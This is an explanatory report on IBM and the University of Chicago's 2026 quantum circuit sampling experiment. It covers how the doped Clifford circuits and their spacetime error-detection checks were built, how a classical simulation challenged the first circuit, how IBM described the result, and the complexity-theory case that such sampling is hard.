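# The IBM and University of Chicago quantum circuit sampling experiment of 2026

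## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 30 July 2026, IBM and researchers from the University of Chicago announced that an IBM quantum computer had carried out a computation beyond the practical reach of classical computers, which are ordinary computers, from laptops to supercomputers. They also announced a lower bound on the computation's accuracy. The quantum computer ran a quantum circuit, a long programme of elementary operations, many times and recorded the random-looking strings of 0s and 1s that came out. IBM (2026) reported a running time of about 15 minutes in its press release. The paper behind the announcement is *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026).

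A quantum computer has quantum advantage when it does a task that classical computers cannot practically match. Several groups have announced quantum advantage since 2019, and programmers using classical computers have since matched at least one of those experiments. They matched the IBM and University of Chicago experiment within about two weeks.

According to PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), IBM's side opened the circuit to challengers on 9 July on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site that compares claims of quantum advantage with the best classical methods. The first version of the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 28 July, two days before the announcement. On 14 August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) reported in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*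 that they had simulated the circuit on 256 graphics processors. Their result agreed with IBM's accuracy bound but refuted the claim that the circuit was beyond the reach of classical computers.

Martiel and colleagues then redesigned the circuit, ran the new one, and replaced the old experiment with it in a later version of the paper. That version cites the simulation, so it dates from after 14 August. The second version of the paper by Manabe and colleagues, posted on 30 October, already refers to "the first version" of the IBM paper. Manabe, Gu and Pan also co-wrote the revised IBM paper.

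| | First circuit | Revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 70 | 64 |
| Arrangement | open line | closed ring |
| Layers of entangling gates | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Reported in | first version of the paper, 28 July 2026 | later version, after 14 August 2026 |

Journalists who write about "the IBM result" mean the first circuit. For example, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) appeared on 31 July, when the first circuit was the only one. The current version of the paper has the same title but describes a different experiment.

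### Qubits, gates and bitstrings

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system, in IBM's machine a small superconducting circuit, whose state is a combination of the two:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

The numbers α and β are the qubit's amplitudes. They can be negative or complex, and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement does not reveal the amplitudes, and it destroys the combination, leaving the qubit in the state that matches the result.

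With several qubits there is one amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s, so *n* qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes. For 70 qubits that makes about 1.2 × 10²¹. At eight bytes each, a plain list of them would fill more than nine billion terabytes. (There are cheaper ways to simulate a circuit than writing out this list, and much of the argument over the IBM experiment is about how much cheaper.)

A gate is a reversible operation that changes the amplitudes. Some gates act on one qubit, while others act on two and can entangle them, which means that their joint state cannot be fully described by describing each qubit separately. A circuit is a sequence of gates, usually arranged in layers that act one after another. The number of layers is the circuit's depth.

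A two-qubit example is enough to show all of this at work. Start with both qubits at 0. Apply a Hadamard gate to the first, which turns |0⟩ into an equal combination of |0⟩ and |1⟩. Then apply a controlled-NOT gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is 1. The result is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

Measuring both qubits now gives 00 half the time and 11 half the time, never 01 or 10. Each outcome is called a bitstring.

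To sample from a distribution is to draw outcomes with the probabilities that the distribution assigns to them, as rolling a die does. For a quantum circuit *C* that starts from all zeros, the probability of drawing the bitstring *x* is

p_C(x) = |⟨x|C|0⟩|²

which is the squared size of the amplitude belonging to *x* at the end of the circuit. Drawing samples and knowing the probabilities are different things. Someone can roll a loaded die all day without knowing how the maker loaded it, and a quantum computer likewise produces bitstrings without ever producing a value of p_C(x).

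In the two-qubit example, a few hundred runs would reveal the distribution, because one could count how often each string came up. Counting does not work at 70 qubits, because there are 2⁷⁰ possible strings and the distribution is very broad. IBM published 2,051 output bitstrings for the first circuit, and in a sample that small practically no string turns up twice. No single string is right or wrong. The output can be correct only as a collection, with likelier strings turning up more often than less likely ones.

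### Pauli operators, Clifford circuits and the T gate

The Pauli operators X, Y and Z are one-qubit operations used throughout this report. X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. Z leaves |0⟩ alone and reverses the sign of the |1⟩ amplitude. Y does both, up to a constant factor. A Pauli operator on many qubits applies X, Y, Z or nothing to each qubit. Physicists use these operators to describe errors, such as an unwanted X that flips a bit or an unwanted Z that flips a sign. They also treat the operators as quantities to measure, each with the possible results +1 and −1.

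A Clifford gate *U* turns every Pauli operator *P* into a Pauli operator *UPU*†, meaning that applying *P* before *U* has the same effect as applying *UPU*† after it. For example, the Hadamard gate turns X into Z and Z into X, and the controlled-NOT gate turns an X on its first qubit into an X on both qubits. A Clifford circuit contains only Clifford gates.

This property gives classical computers a shortcut. A Z on any one of the *n* qubits leaves the all-zeros starting state unchanged. Carrying each of these *n* Z operators through the circuit, gate by gate, produces *n* Pauli operators that leave the final state unchanged, and together they determine that state completely. In the two-qubit example, the Z on the first qubit becomes an X after the Hadamard gate and then an X on both qubits after the controlled-NOT. The Z on the second qubit becomes a Z on both. X on both qubits leaves the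 final state unchanged because it swaps |00⟩ and |11⟩, which keeps their sum the same. Z on both also leaves it unchanged, because it reverses the sign of |11⟩ twice.

If a Clifford circuit starts with every qubit at zero, the state it produces is called a stabilizer state. The Pauli operators that leave that state unchanged are its stabilizers. A list of 70 independent stabilizers fully describes a 70-qubit state. Each one takes two bits per qubit plus one for a sign, so the list needs fewer than 10,000 bits and replaces about 10²¹ amplitudes. A laptop can therefore simulate a Clifford circuit of this size, however entangled the qubits become.

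The T gate breaks the shortcut. It multiplies the |1⟩ amplitude by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn, where Z makes half a turn. That looks like a small change, but an X pushed through a T gate comes out as

(X + Y)/√2

which is a sum of two Pauli operators and no longer a single one. A later T gate can split each term again, so after *t* T gates the bookkeeping can run to 2ᵗ terms. Cleverer methods slow this growth, but every known simulator that works by extending the Clifford shortcut becomes exponentially slower as T gates accumulate.

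The IBM and Chicago circuits are large Clifford circuits "doped" with inserted T gates, and Martiel and colleagues call the scheme doped Clifford sampling. The number of T gates is not a general measure of how hard a circuit is to simulate. A simulator that does not track Pauli operators can need an amount of computation that does not depend on the T gates, and Manabe and colleagues used one of that kind.

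### Fidelity

Real gates make errors, so the machine ends a run in some noisy state ρ and not in the ideal state |C⟩ that the circuit defines. Fidelity is the overlap between the two:

F = ⟨C|ρ|C⟩

The fidelity is 1 if the machine made exactly the ideal state and 0 if it made a state with no overlap with the ideal one. It can be read as the probability that ρ would pass a perfect test for being |C⟩, if anyone could build one. It is not the share of correct bitstrings, since a single bitstring is neither correct nor incorrect. Pure noise has a fidelity of 2⁻ⁿ, which is very close to 0 for 70 qubits.

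Fidelity falls quickly as a circuit grows, because every gate can introduce an error. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, gives the usual rule of thumb that F is roughly (1 − ε)ⁿᵈ for a circuit with *n* qubits and *d* layers, where ε is the probability of an error on each qubit in each layer. The first circuit had 2,415 two-qubit gates. If each had a 0.2% chance of failing and nothing was done about the errors, the fidelity would be about 0.008. Earlier sampling experiments reached about 0.001, according to Hangleiter.

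### Random circuit sampling and the problem of checking it

The experiment belongs to a line of work that began with random circuit sampling. In that task, experimenters draw a circuit at random according to fixed rules, run it many times, and record the bitstrings. A computer, quantum or classical, succeeds if its bitstrings follow the distribution defined by that circuit. Google's team ran the first large version in 2019, on 53 qubits.

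Hangleiter, a physicist at Berkeley and ETH Zurich, is convinced that such experiments have shown quantum advantage, but acknowledges that the task is contrived. Its designers' only aim was to find the smallest and most noise-tolerant computation that is still very hard for classical machines. They made the circuits random because visible structure may offer a shortcut, as it does in Clifford circuits, while a typical random circuit has no known shortcut.

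How does one tell whether the bitstrings are any good? The standard score is the linear cross-entropy benchmark, XEB for short. Take the bitstrings that the machine produced, compute for each one the probability that the ideal circuit would have given it, and average:

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p_C(x) over the observed strings) − 1

If the machine outputs uniformly random bits, the average probability is 2⁻ⁿ and the score is 0. A random circuit makes some strings much more likely than others, and an error-free machine produces those strings more often. The average is then about twice 2⁻ⁿ, which gives a score of about 1. For certain kinds of noise, a score between 0 and 1 is close to the fidelity.

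Estimating the score doesn't take many samples when the fidelity is reasonably high. Hangleiter puts the requirement at 1/F² samples or more, where F is the fidelity. A fidelity of 0.001 therefore requires at least a million bitstrings. At a fidelity of 0.3, a dozen would begin to distinguish the output from noise, and a couple of thousand give a usable estimate.

The trouble is p_C(x). The machine does not supply it, so a classical computer has to calculate it from the description of the circuit, and the whole interest of the task lies in that calculation being out of reach. While the circuits are small the score is easy to compute and the experiment proves little. As they grow, the score becomes too expensive at just about the point where the experiment becomes interesting. Deshpande, Fefferman, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Peaked quantum advantage using error correction*, put it bluntly: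 experimenters can verify these experiments only in the regime where they can also simulate them. (Deshpande, Fefferman and Ghosh are also authors of the IBM and Chicago paper.)

A better score would probably not make checking efficient. The theoretical paper *A game of quantum advantage* indicates that if classical computers cannot efficiently simulate random circuits, as most specialists believe, then the circuits' outputs cannot be efficiently checked either. Even an efficient test that only distinguished the outputs from fair coin flips would contradict a conjecture in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires.

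Experimenters have therefore estimated the XEB indirectly, by measuring smaller circuits and extrapolating, by running full-size circuits with enough structure to be simulated, or by calculating an easier quantity that should track the XEB. Since the XEB is itself only a stand-in for the fidelity, Hangleiter calls the result "a proxy of a proxy". IBM's blog post from the day of the announcement, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, repeats the phrase as a criticism of the earlier experiments. The extrapolation can be wrong because noise may behave differently in the large circuit than in the small or simplified one.

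Doped Clifford sampling is an attempt to avoid relying on the XEB score. Without its T gates, the circuit produces a stabilizer state, whose fidelity the experimenters can measure efficiently. They use that measurement to argue for a lower bound on the fidelity of the hard circuit, which includes the T gates. The argument requires assumptions about the device's noise, but weaker ones than XEB requires.

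### Accuracy and classical difficulty as separate claims

IBM's blog post defines quantum advantage as a quantum computer going beyond what classical computing can achieve alone, with a result that can be rigorously validated. The University of Chicago's *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer* similarly refers to outperforming classical computers "on trusted computations". This standard is sensible, but it combines two claims. They are that the output is accurate, meaning the state the machine made had at least the stated fidelity, and that no classical computer can practically produce output as good. Hangleiter asks separately whether an experiment solved its task correctly and whether it beat the best classical attempt.

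Either claim can be true without the other. If the T gates were removed from IBM's circuit, the machine would prepare a stabilizer state with a fidelity that anyone could check, but a laptop could sample from that state too. With the T gates included, the ideal circuit would still be hard to simulate even if the machine were so noisy that its output was effectively random, but a laptop could match that output by generating random bits.

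High fidelity is evidence that the computation went well, and it also makes the result harder to imitate classically, because a classical simulation only has to match what the machine achieved, not the ideal circuit. Hangleiter defines the task precisely as sampling from the output of any state whose fidelity with the ideal state is at least some threshold δ. A lower δ allows a rougher approximation, which can save a useful amount of computation, although the best known classical methods for random circuits still need exponential resources.

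A fidelity bound for a run in July 2026 will still be true in ten years if the reasoning behind it is sound, but the other claim is only about the algorithms and machines that exist when it is made. Hangleiter's definition of quantum advantage therefore includes the words "at the time", and Martiel and colleagues expect the time needed to simulate even their revised circuit to change as methods and hardware improve.

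## How the sampled circuit was built

Martiel and colleagues first generated a random Clifford circuit, then attached extra qubits to detect errors in it, and finally inserted T gates where they would not disturb the error detection. If the T gates had been inserted first, almost none of the possible error checks would have worked.

### The Clifford skeleton

The skeleton's only two-qubit gate is the controlled-Z (CZ) gate, which reverses the sign of an amplitude if both qubits are 1 and otherwise does nothing. The circuit starts with a Hadamard gate on every qubit, followed by layers of CZ gates that alternate between two patterns. One pattern joins qubits 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and the other joins 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. On the first circuit's open line, Manabe and colleagues count 34 and 35 CZ gates in alternate layers, which gives the total of 2,415. On the revised circuit's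 ring, the last qubit also pairs with the first, so every layer has 32 CZ gates and the 73 layers have 2,336.

After each CZ layer, every qubit goes through a √X gate, which makes an X gate when applied twice. An S gate comes just before about half of these √X gates, chosen at random. The S gate multiplies the |1⟩ amplitude by i and is equal to two T gates in a row. Both √X and S are Clifford gates. A last layer of one-qubit Clifford gates turns the output into a graph state, a stabilizer state that a drawing of dots and lines describes completely. Each dot is a qubit, and each qubit has one stabilizer, which applies X to that qubit and Z to every qubit joined to it by a line.

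The error checks depend on how these gates change Pauli operators. Ignoring signs, S swaps X and Y, while √X swaps Y and Z. A CZ gate leaves a Z unchanged, but an X or Y on one of its qubits adds a Z to the other. A lone Z therefore becomes a Y at the next √X gate, and the CZ gate after that puts a Z on a neighbouring qubit. From then on, the operator can grow by one qubit in each direction with every layer. Errors spread in the same way, which harms the computation but helps with detection, because an error in the middle of the chain soon affects qubits that have a detector attached.

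The circuit has about as many layers as qubits. Martiel and colleagues justify this depth by citing a result that a Clifford circuit on a line can produce any stabilizer state once its depth is proportional to the number of qubits. At that depth the circuit can reach the maximum possible entanglement, so classical methods that rely on low entanglement don't work.

### Checks spread over space and time

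A Clifford circuit changes every Pauli operator in a way known in advance, so any other change reveals an error. Measuring a stabilizer of the final state can reveal errors, since an error-free state always gives +1 and a −1 means an error occurred, but the measurement can easily introduce more errors than it catches. The stabilizers of a highly entangled state tend to involve qubits all along the chain, while each qubit on IBM's chip connects to at most three others, so measuring such a stabilizer takes many extra gates.

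A spacetime check spreads the test over time, so it can involve fewer qubits. *Low-overhead error detection with spacetime codes* (Martiel and Javadi-Abhari, 2025) compared the two kinds of test in a noisy simulation of a 26-qubit circuit. About a thousand times as many runs passed with spacetime checks, and the error rate among those runs was 70% better.

To define a check, divide each qubit's timeline into wires, where a wire is the stretch between one gate and the next. Now insert Pauli operators on some of the wires. Inserting an operator *P* on wire *w* has the same effect as inserting another Pauli operator at the very start of the circuit, namely

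B(P, w) = A†PA

where *A* is the part of the circuit before *w*. The inserted operators form a valid check if, pulled back to the start in this way, they cancel:

B(P₁, w₁) · B(P₂, w₂) · … · B(P_k, w_k) = I

Here I is the identity, which does nothing, and the condition ignores an overall phase. When the condition holds, the extra operators don't change what the circuit does. Because the IBM circuits start with every qubit in the zero state, the product may also consist only of Z operators.

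An extra qubit, or ancilla, turns this pattern into a measurement. It starts in the plus state, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. At each chosen wire, a controlled-Pauli gate applies the chosen operator to the data qubit only if the ancilla is 1. The computation has two branches, one with none of the inserted operators and one with all of them. If no error occurs, both branches leave the data qubits in the same state, and the ancilla ends in the plus state. An error can give the second branch a minus sign relative to the first, which leaves the ancilla in (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A Hadamard gate followed by an ordinary measurement then gives 0 for the plus state and 1 for the other. The syndrome of a run is the list of outcomes for all the ancillas.

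The smallest example has one data qubit and a single Hadamard gate, H. The ancilla controls an X gate on the data qubit before H and a Z gate after it. Moving the Z back through H turns it into an X, which cancels the other X, so the check is valid.

Suppose a Z error occurs between the controlled-X and H. In the second branch, the data qubit goes through X, the Z error, H and then Z. Moving the error past the X introduces a minus sign, because XZ = −ZX, and the ancilla reads 1. An X error at the same place commutes with the X, meaning that their order makes no difference, so no minus sign appears and the ancilla reads 0. The check therefore detects Pauli errors at that place that do not commute with X, and misses X errors. On the other side of H, it detects those that do not commute with Z, and misses Z errors.

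| Place | Watched operator | Errors detected | Error missed | T gate allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between controlled-X and H | X | Y and Z | X | no |
| Between H and controlled-Z | Z | X and Y | Z | yes |

A T gate after H doesn't affect the check, because T commutes with Z and the inserted operators still cancel. A T gate before H breaks the check, because XTX is the inverse of T (up to a phase) and the operators no longer cancel. The two branches then generally leave the data qubit in different states, so the ancilla becomes entangled with it and can read 1 even when no error has occurred.

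The same method works for a large circuit. A program takes the ancilla's final measurement, traces it backwards through the whole circuit, including the check's own gates, and records the Pauli operator that appears on every wire. This record is called the back-cumulant. A single Pauli error triggers the check if it does not commute with the operator recorded at its location. An ancilla that touches only one data qubit can detect errors many qubits away, because the CZ gates carry the operator there. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari point out that such checks therefore work best on deep circuits, contrary to what one might expect.

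The checks can miss some errors. Two errors that would each trigger the same check cancel out if both occur. Errors near the end of the circuit may also go undetected, because they occur after the ancilla last interacts with the data qubits or too late to spread to a qubit it interacts with.

### Where the codes came from

Bacon, Flammia and colleagues introduced the codes in *Sparse Quantum Codes from Quantum Circuits* (2014) because they wanted error-correcting codes in which each measurement involves only a few qubits, rather than a way to protect computations. They built one by taking a Clifford circuit and putting a physical qubit at every point of its space and time, so that each gate became a small set of constraints on the qubits around it. The circuit only specified the code and did not have to be run.

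Delfosse and Paetznick (2023), in *Spacetime codes of Clifford circuits*, used the correspondence to find faults in the circuit itself. The outcomes of several measurements in a circuit may have to obey certain rules, and a broken rule reveals a fault. In one of their small examples, three outcome bits must add up to an even number. They showed how to find all such rules for any Clifford circuit and how to translate the faults into errors in an ordinary code, for which correction methods already existed.

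That works only if the circuit contains measurements with some redundancy. The IBM skeleton has none until its final measurement. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari developed a practical way to choose which measurements to add to such a circuit, and tested it on IBM processors with Clifford circuits of up to 50 qubits and 2,450 CZ gates.

### Choosing the checks

In the 2026 experiments, each ancilla sits next to a data qubit and interacts only with that qubit. Choosing a check therefore means choosing which Pauli operators to place on that qubit's wires.

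The validity condition is a set of linear equations. Two bits describe the Pauli operator on each qubit, one for X and one for Z, with both set for Y. Multiplying Pauli operators means adding these bits modulo 2. The revised circuit has 64 equations, one for the X bit of each qubit. The Z bits do not matter because the circuit starts from all zeros. A data qubit in this circuit has 73 wires that directly follow a CZ gate, which gives 146 unknown bits. At least 2⁸² combinations of these bits satisfy the equations, so every ancilla has at least about 5 × 10²⁴ valid checks.

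Most of these solutions would make matters worse, because every Pauli operator in a check needs another two-qubit gate, which can itself fail, and a typical solution has operators on most of the wires. The solutions with the fewest operators are often no better. A check with just two operators may enclose only a single gate, as in the Hadamard example above. Such a check adds more errors than it detects, so a good check needs a large watched region as well as few operators.

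Finding the valid check with the fewest operators is equivalent to decoding an arbitrary linear code, which is a hard problem in general. Martiel and colleagues therefore used a fast search that isn't guaranteed to find the best check. Their program selects half of the data qubit's wires, picks two of them at random and tries all nine pairs of Pauli operators there. It then adds operators to each pair one at a time, trying to shrink what remains of the pulled-back product until the operators cancel. A thousand repetitions give up to 9,000 candidate checks for each ancilla.

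The program then scores the candidates against a model of the noise. After each two-qubit gate, any of the 15 possible Pauli errors on the two qubits can occur, each at its own rate λ. The program deletes from the model every error that the candidate or an earlier check detects, and computes

Γ = exp(2 Σ λ)

where the sum runs over the errors that are left. Lower is better. Since the model includes the candidate's own gates, an expensive check raises its own score. The method considers errors one at a time, however, and so ignores pairs that cancel. It is also only as good as the assumed noise, for which the team used a 0.2% error rate per CZ gate and a coherence time (how long an idle qubit keeps its state) of 200 microseconds.

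For the revised circuit, the team first looked for the best ring of 64 data qubits on the processor, because the data qubits account for most of the gates. Nineteen neighbouring qubits could serve as ancillas. The team chose checks for all 19 and simulated adding them one by one, with 100 million runs for each step. Some checks left the share of accepted runs unchanged and slightly lowered the fidelity. Those checks detected no new errors, while errors on their ancillas could spread to the data qubits. The team removed them by hand and repeated the selection until no such checks remained. This left 12 ancillas, for a total of 76 qubits.

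The first circuit had 27 ancillas, for a total of 97 qubits. Coupling the ancillas to the data qubits added 454 CZ gates, about 17 per check, to the 2,415 in the skeleton, an increase of 19%. Martiel and colleagues reported that these checks detected 92% of all possible single errors.

### Placing the T gates

Once the checks were fixed, the team listed the wires directly after a CZ gate on which a Z error would escape every check. On such a wire, each check watches either Z or nothing. A T gate there escapes too, because it is a weighted sum of doing nothing and applying Z:

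T = ½(1 + e^(iπ/4)) I + ½(1 − e^(iπ/4)) Z

Neither term changes the outcome of any ancilla, so neither does their sum. Without errors, every ancilla still reads 0.

The checks also still detect the same errors. An X error just before a T gate is equivalent to an X error after the gate together with a quarter turn of the same kind as S. This quarter turn is again a sum of I and Z at a place where no check detects Z, so the syndrome is the same as it would have been without the T gate. The argument for the fidelity bound relies on the syndromes being unchanged, but it has to allow for the T gate changing the error's effect on the data.

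The team removed some of the permitted T gates because they were redundant. Those that could be moved to the start of the circuit as pure Z-type rotations would have had no effect on the all-zeros state. Those that could be moved to the end in the same form would have changed phases but not the probabilities of the measured bits. When two T gates were equivalent and nothing between them prevented them from merging into a Clifford gate, the team deleted one at random. After several rounds, 468 T gates remained in the first circuit and 314 in the revised one, occupying roughly 10% and 7% of the wires that follow a CZ gate.

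The T gates are sparse in most layers of the circuit and denser in the last few, where errors also most easily escape the checks. Bunching the T gates together could make a circuit closer to a Clifford circuit than the number of T gates suggests. Martiel and colleagues tested this on 20-qubit circuits with 100 T gates each, using the stabilizer Rényi entropy, which measures how far a state is from being a stabilizer state. The entropy was at most 18.00 for circuits with unrestricted T gates and at least 17.66 for those with T gates restricted to fit the checks, so the restriction reduced it only slightly at that size. The team calculated the entropy exactly, which would be hard to do at 64 qubits.

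The reason for placing the T gates last is now easy to state in numbers. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari had earlier considered circuits that already contain T gates, and looked for checks compatible with all of them. Each T gate adds one more equation, and each independent equation halves the number of valid checks. With 146 unknowns and 64 equations to begin with, another 314 equations would generally leave no valid check at all on a data qubit of the revised circuit. (They also found a repair, which is to enclose an offending T gate between two more controlled-Pauli gates. It works only on wires that the ancilla can reach, and the extra gates bring extra errors.)

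Choosing the checks first avoids the problem, but the designers can then put T gates only where they are compatible with the checks. This matters little in a sampling experiment, where any sufficiently hard circuit will do. It would be a serious restriction for a circuit meant to factor a number or simulate a molecule, because the algorithm determines where the non-Clifford gates go.

Earlier proposals for hard sampling with Clifford circuits put the non-Clifford part only at the edges, either by preparing the input qubits in special states or by measuring the output qubits in non-Clifford directions. The non-Clifford part therefore grows only in proportion to the number of qubits. Placing T gates inside the circuit allows much faster growth. A circuit with *n* qubits and about *n* layers has on the order of *n*² wires, so if a fixed share of them can take a T gate, the number of T gates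 also grows as *n*². The first circuit had 6.7 T gates per qubit and the revised one had 4.9.

The condition about a fixed share matters because every place that can take a T gate is also a place where a Z error goes undetected. A set of checks that detected every single error would therefore leave no room for T gates. Larger circuits need better error detection to maintain their fidelity, and better detection leaves a smaller share of the wires free. The geometry allows growth as *n*², but two circuits of similar size cannot show whether experiments will follow it.

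### Error detection and the "70 logical qubits"

The experiment detected errors and discarded the runs in which they occurred, but it did not correct any. IBM's press release nevertheless described the method as "a new error correction method to encode 70 logical qubits", and the University of Chicago also called it error correction. IT-Online, reporting the announcement, ranked the experiment among "the world's largest-known error correction demonstrations".

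The Hadamard example shows why detection is not enough for correction. When its ancilla reads 1, the cause may be a Z error before H, which is equivalent to an X error after it, or a Y error on either side. X and Y errors need different corrections, and the ancilla's value doesn't show which one to apply. The syndrome from 27 ancillas contains more information, but each check covers a large region, and many different errors produce the same syndrome. Correction would require locating errors as well as detecting them, and Martiel and Javadi-Abhari list it as future work.

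Martiel and colleagues are careful to write of "error detection", and they say that the first circuit's code approaches distance 2. The distance of a code is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can damage the encoded information without being detected. A code of distance 2 detects any single error, but correcting any single error requires distance 3. The first circuit's code fell somewhat short of distance 2 because 8% of single errors escaped the checks. IBM's blog post correctly describes how the team discarded runs, but then says that the T gates preserve the structure "needed for error correction".

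"Logical qubit" also has an unusual meaning here. The term normally refers to a qubit whose state is spread over several physical qubits, so that damage to one need not destroy it. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari estimate that even the most efficient error-correcting codes need ten to a hundred times as many physical qubits as logical ones to reach a useful distance. A small error-detecting code can encode two logical qubits in four physical ones, but it makes some gates awkward. They say that circuits like theirs could use only one logical qubit per block of four. Seventy logical qubits would then require 280 physical qubits, whereas IBM used 97.

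IBM needed so few physical qubits because each of its 70 logical qubits is one physical qubit on the chip. These 70 qubits carry out the computation, and 27 ancillas check it. The code protects the circuit as a whole and does not store any individual qubit redundantly. Calling the 70 qubits "logical" is defensible within the theory of spacetime codes, in which the circuit is the encoded object, but comparing them with 70 logical qubits in a surface-code experiment would be badly misleading.

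Error detection needs fewer qubits than full error correction, but it discards many runs. If *F* is the fidelity of the circuit without protection, even perfect detection keeps only a fraction *F* of the runs. In the first experiment, about one run in 1,700 survived. Full error correction avoids this loss by repairing errors as they arise. Error mitigation, the other common approach on today's machines, needs few or no extra qubits, but it is no use for sampling because it improves only estimates of averages over many runs, not individual bitstrings. Post-selection, which discards runs with detected errors, does produce cleaner bitstrings, and IBM's superconducting processors run fast enough to make up for many discarded runs. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this will not work indefinitely as circuits get larger.

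## What has been proved about the difficulty of simulating it

Martiel and colleagues proved that no efficient classical program can sample perfectly from every circuit in a certain large family, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong. A program is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of qubits *n*. The circuits that IBM ran belong to this family, but the proof does not show that those particular circuits are hard to simulate. It also does not rule out an efficient program that samples with small errors.

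### A family that can run any quantum computation

Every circuit in the family alternates between the same two patterns of CZ gates as the experiment, with a Hadamard gate on every qubit before each CZ layer. After each CZ layer, a Z rotation multiplies each qubit's |1⟩ amplitude by e^(iφ). The designer can choose each angle φ freely. T and S gates are Z rotations with fixed angles.

The experiment used √X gates where the family has Hadamard gates. A √X gate equals a Hadamard gate between two Z rotations, up to an overall phase, and Z rotations pass through CZ gates unchanged. IBM's circuits therefore fit the family's pattern, apart from their last layer of one-qubit gates, and all their angles are multiples of an eighth of a turn.

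Theorem S3, in the supplement to the paper by Martiel and colleagues, states that this family is universal if the angles are programmable and the number of layers can grow polynomially with *n*. This means that, with the right angles, it can carry out any quantum computation with only a polynomial increase in size.

The proof starts with all the rotations turned off. One round then consists of Hadamard gates, the first CZ pattern, Hadamard gates again and the second CZ pattern. Each round turns a Pauli operator into another Pauli operator. On a line of four qubits, for example, an X on the third qubit changes as follows, ignoring signs:

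X₃ → Z₂X₃ → X₁X₃ → X₁Z₂X₃ → X₃

After four rounds it is back where it started. On a line of *n* qubits, every Pauli operator returns to itself after a number of rounds proportional to *n*, so that many rounds together have no effect. On a closed ring, 3*n* rounds are enough if *n* is a power of 2.

The effect of turning on a single rotation in this do-nothing sequence depends on its position. In the last layer, it acts as an ordinary Z rotation. Just after the first Hadamard gates, it acts as an X rotation, because a Hadamard gate turns Z into X. Just after the second set of Hadamard gates, it acts on two neighbouring qubits at once, because moving it back to the start takes it through a CZ gate. Z and X rotations combine to make any one-qubit gate, and the two-qubit rotation entangles neighbours. These gates are enough for any quantum computation, so a designer can build any computation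 by running many such sequences in a row, with different rotations turned on in each.

### Counting problems and the polynomial hierarchy

Universality matters because some quantum circuits have output probabilities that encode the answers to very hard counting problems. Take a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables, and let *s* be the number of assignments, out of 2ᵐ, that make it true. A quantum circuit can prepare an equal combination of all the assignments, reverse the sign of those that make the formula true, and apply a Hadamard gate to each qubit. The probability of then measuring all zeros is

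(1 − 2s/2ᵐ)²

The exact value of this probability determines *s*, except that it does not distinguish *s* from 2ᵐ − *s*. A small change to the formula removes this ambiguity.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in #P. Even deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment is probably beyond efficient computation, and counting the assignments is at least as hard.

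A quantum computer cannot find *s* this way either. It only produces samples, and two different values of *s* can give probabilities that differ by as little as about 4/2²ᵐ. Probabilities that are hard to compute therefore don't automatically make sampling hard. The link between the two is that a classical program, unlike a quantum computer, gets its randomness from coin flips, so the probability of an output is the share of coin sequences that lead to it. Larry Stockmeyer showed that a computer could estimate such a share to within a small percentage if it had help with problems in the class NP, whose solutions, like satisfying assignments, are easy to check. As *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) explains, hardness proofs for sampling generally combine Stockmeyer's theorem with a #P-hard probability.

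The last ingredient is the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of problem classes arranged in levels. NP, on the first level, contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that...?" The second level contains questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*...?", and each further level adds another alternation. Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the levels below it do not, but nobody has proved this. Stockmeyer's method lies within the third level. Toda's theorem shows that a method for solving #P problems would solve every problem in the hierarchy.

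If an efficient classical program could sample exactly from every circuit in the family, Stockmeyer's method would estimate #P-hard output probabilities within the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. By Toda's theorem, all the higher levels would then equal the third, which complexity theorists call a collapse. Martiel and colleagues derive the same collapse slightly differently in their Lemma S4, by considering what a sampler could compute if one kept only the runs with a chosen, possibly very rare, outcome.

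### From the hardest circuits to typical ones

Lemma S4 only rules out a program that works for every choice of angles. A program could still work for almost all choices and fail on a few specially constructed ones. Martiel and colleagues address this with a method from *Quantum Supremacy and the Complexity of Random Circuit Sampling* (2018), which shows how a program that worked for most circuits could be used to solve the hardest ones.

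Let α be the list of angles in a hard circuit, and draw a random angle β for each of its *M* rotations. Then define a series of circuits with the angles

α + (1 − θ)β

At θ = 1 this is the hard circuit. At θ = 0 every angle is uniformly random, so the circuit is typical. For small θ the circuit is still nearly typical, because the distribution of its angles differs from uniform by at most *M*θ.

The output probability changes smoothly with θ, and a polynomial approximates it very closely. The polynomial comes from truncating each rotation's Taylor series in θ after the power *K*. Each amplitude involves products of *M* truncated series, so its degree in θ is at most *MK*. A probability is the squared magnitude of an amplitude, so the polynomial's degree *d* is at most 2*MK*.

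Just as two points determine a straight line, *d* + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree *d*. One can therefore use the program to compute the probability at many small values of θ, where the circuits are nearly typical, and work out the polynomial from these values. Evaluating it at θ = 1 gives the output probability of the hard circuit.

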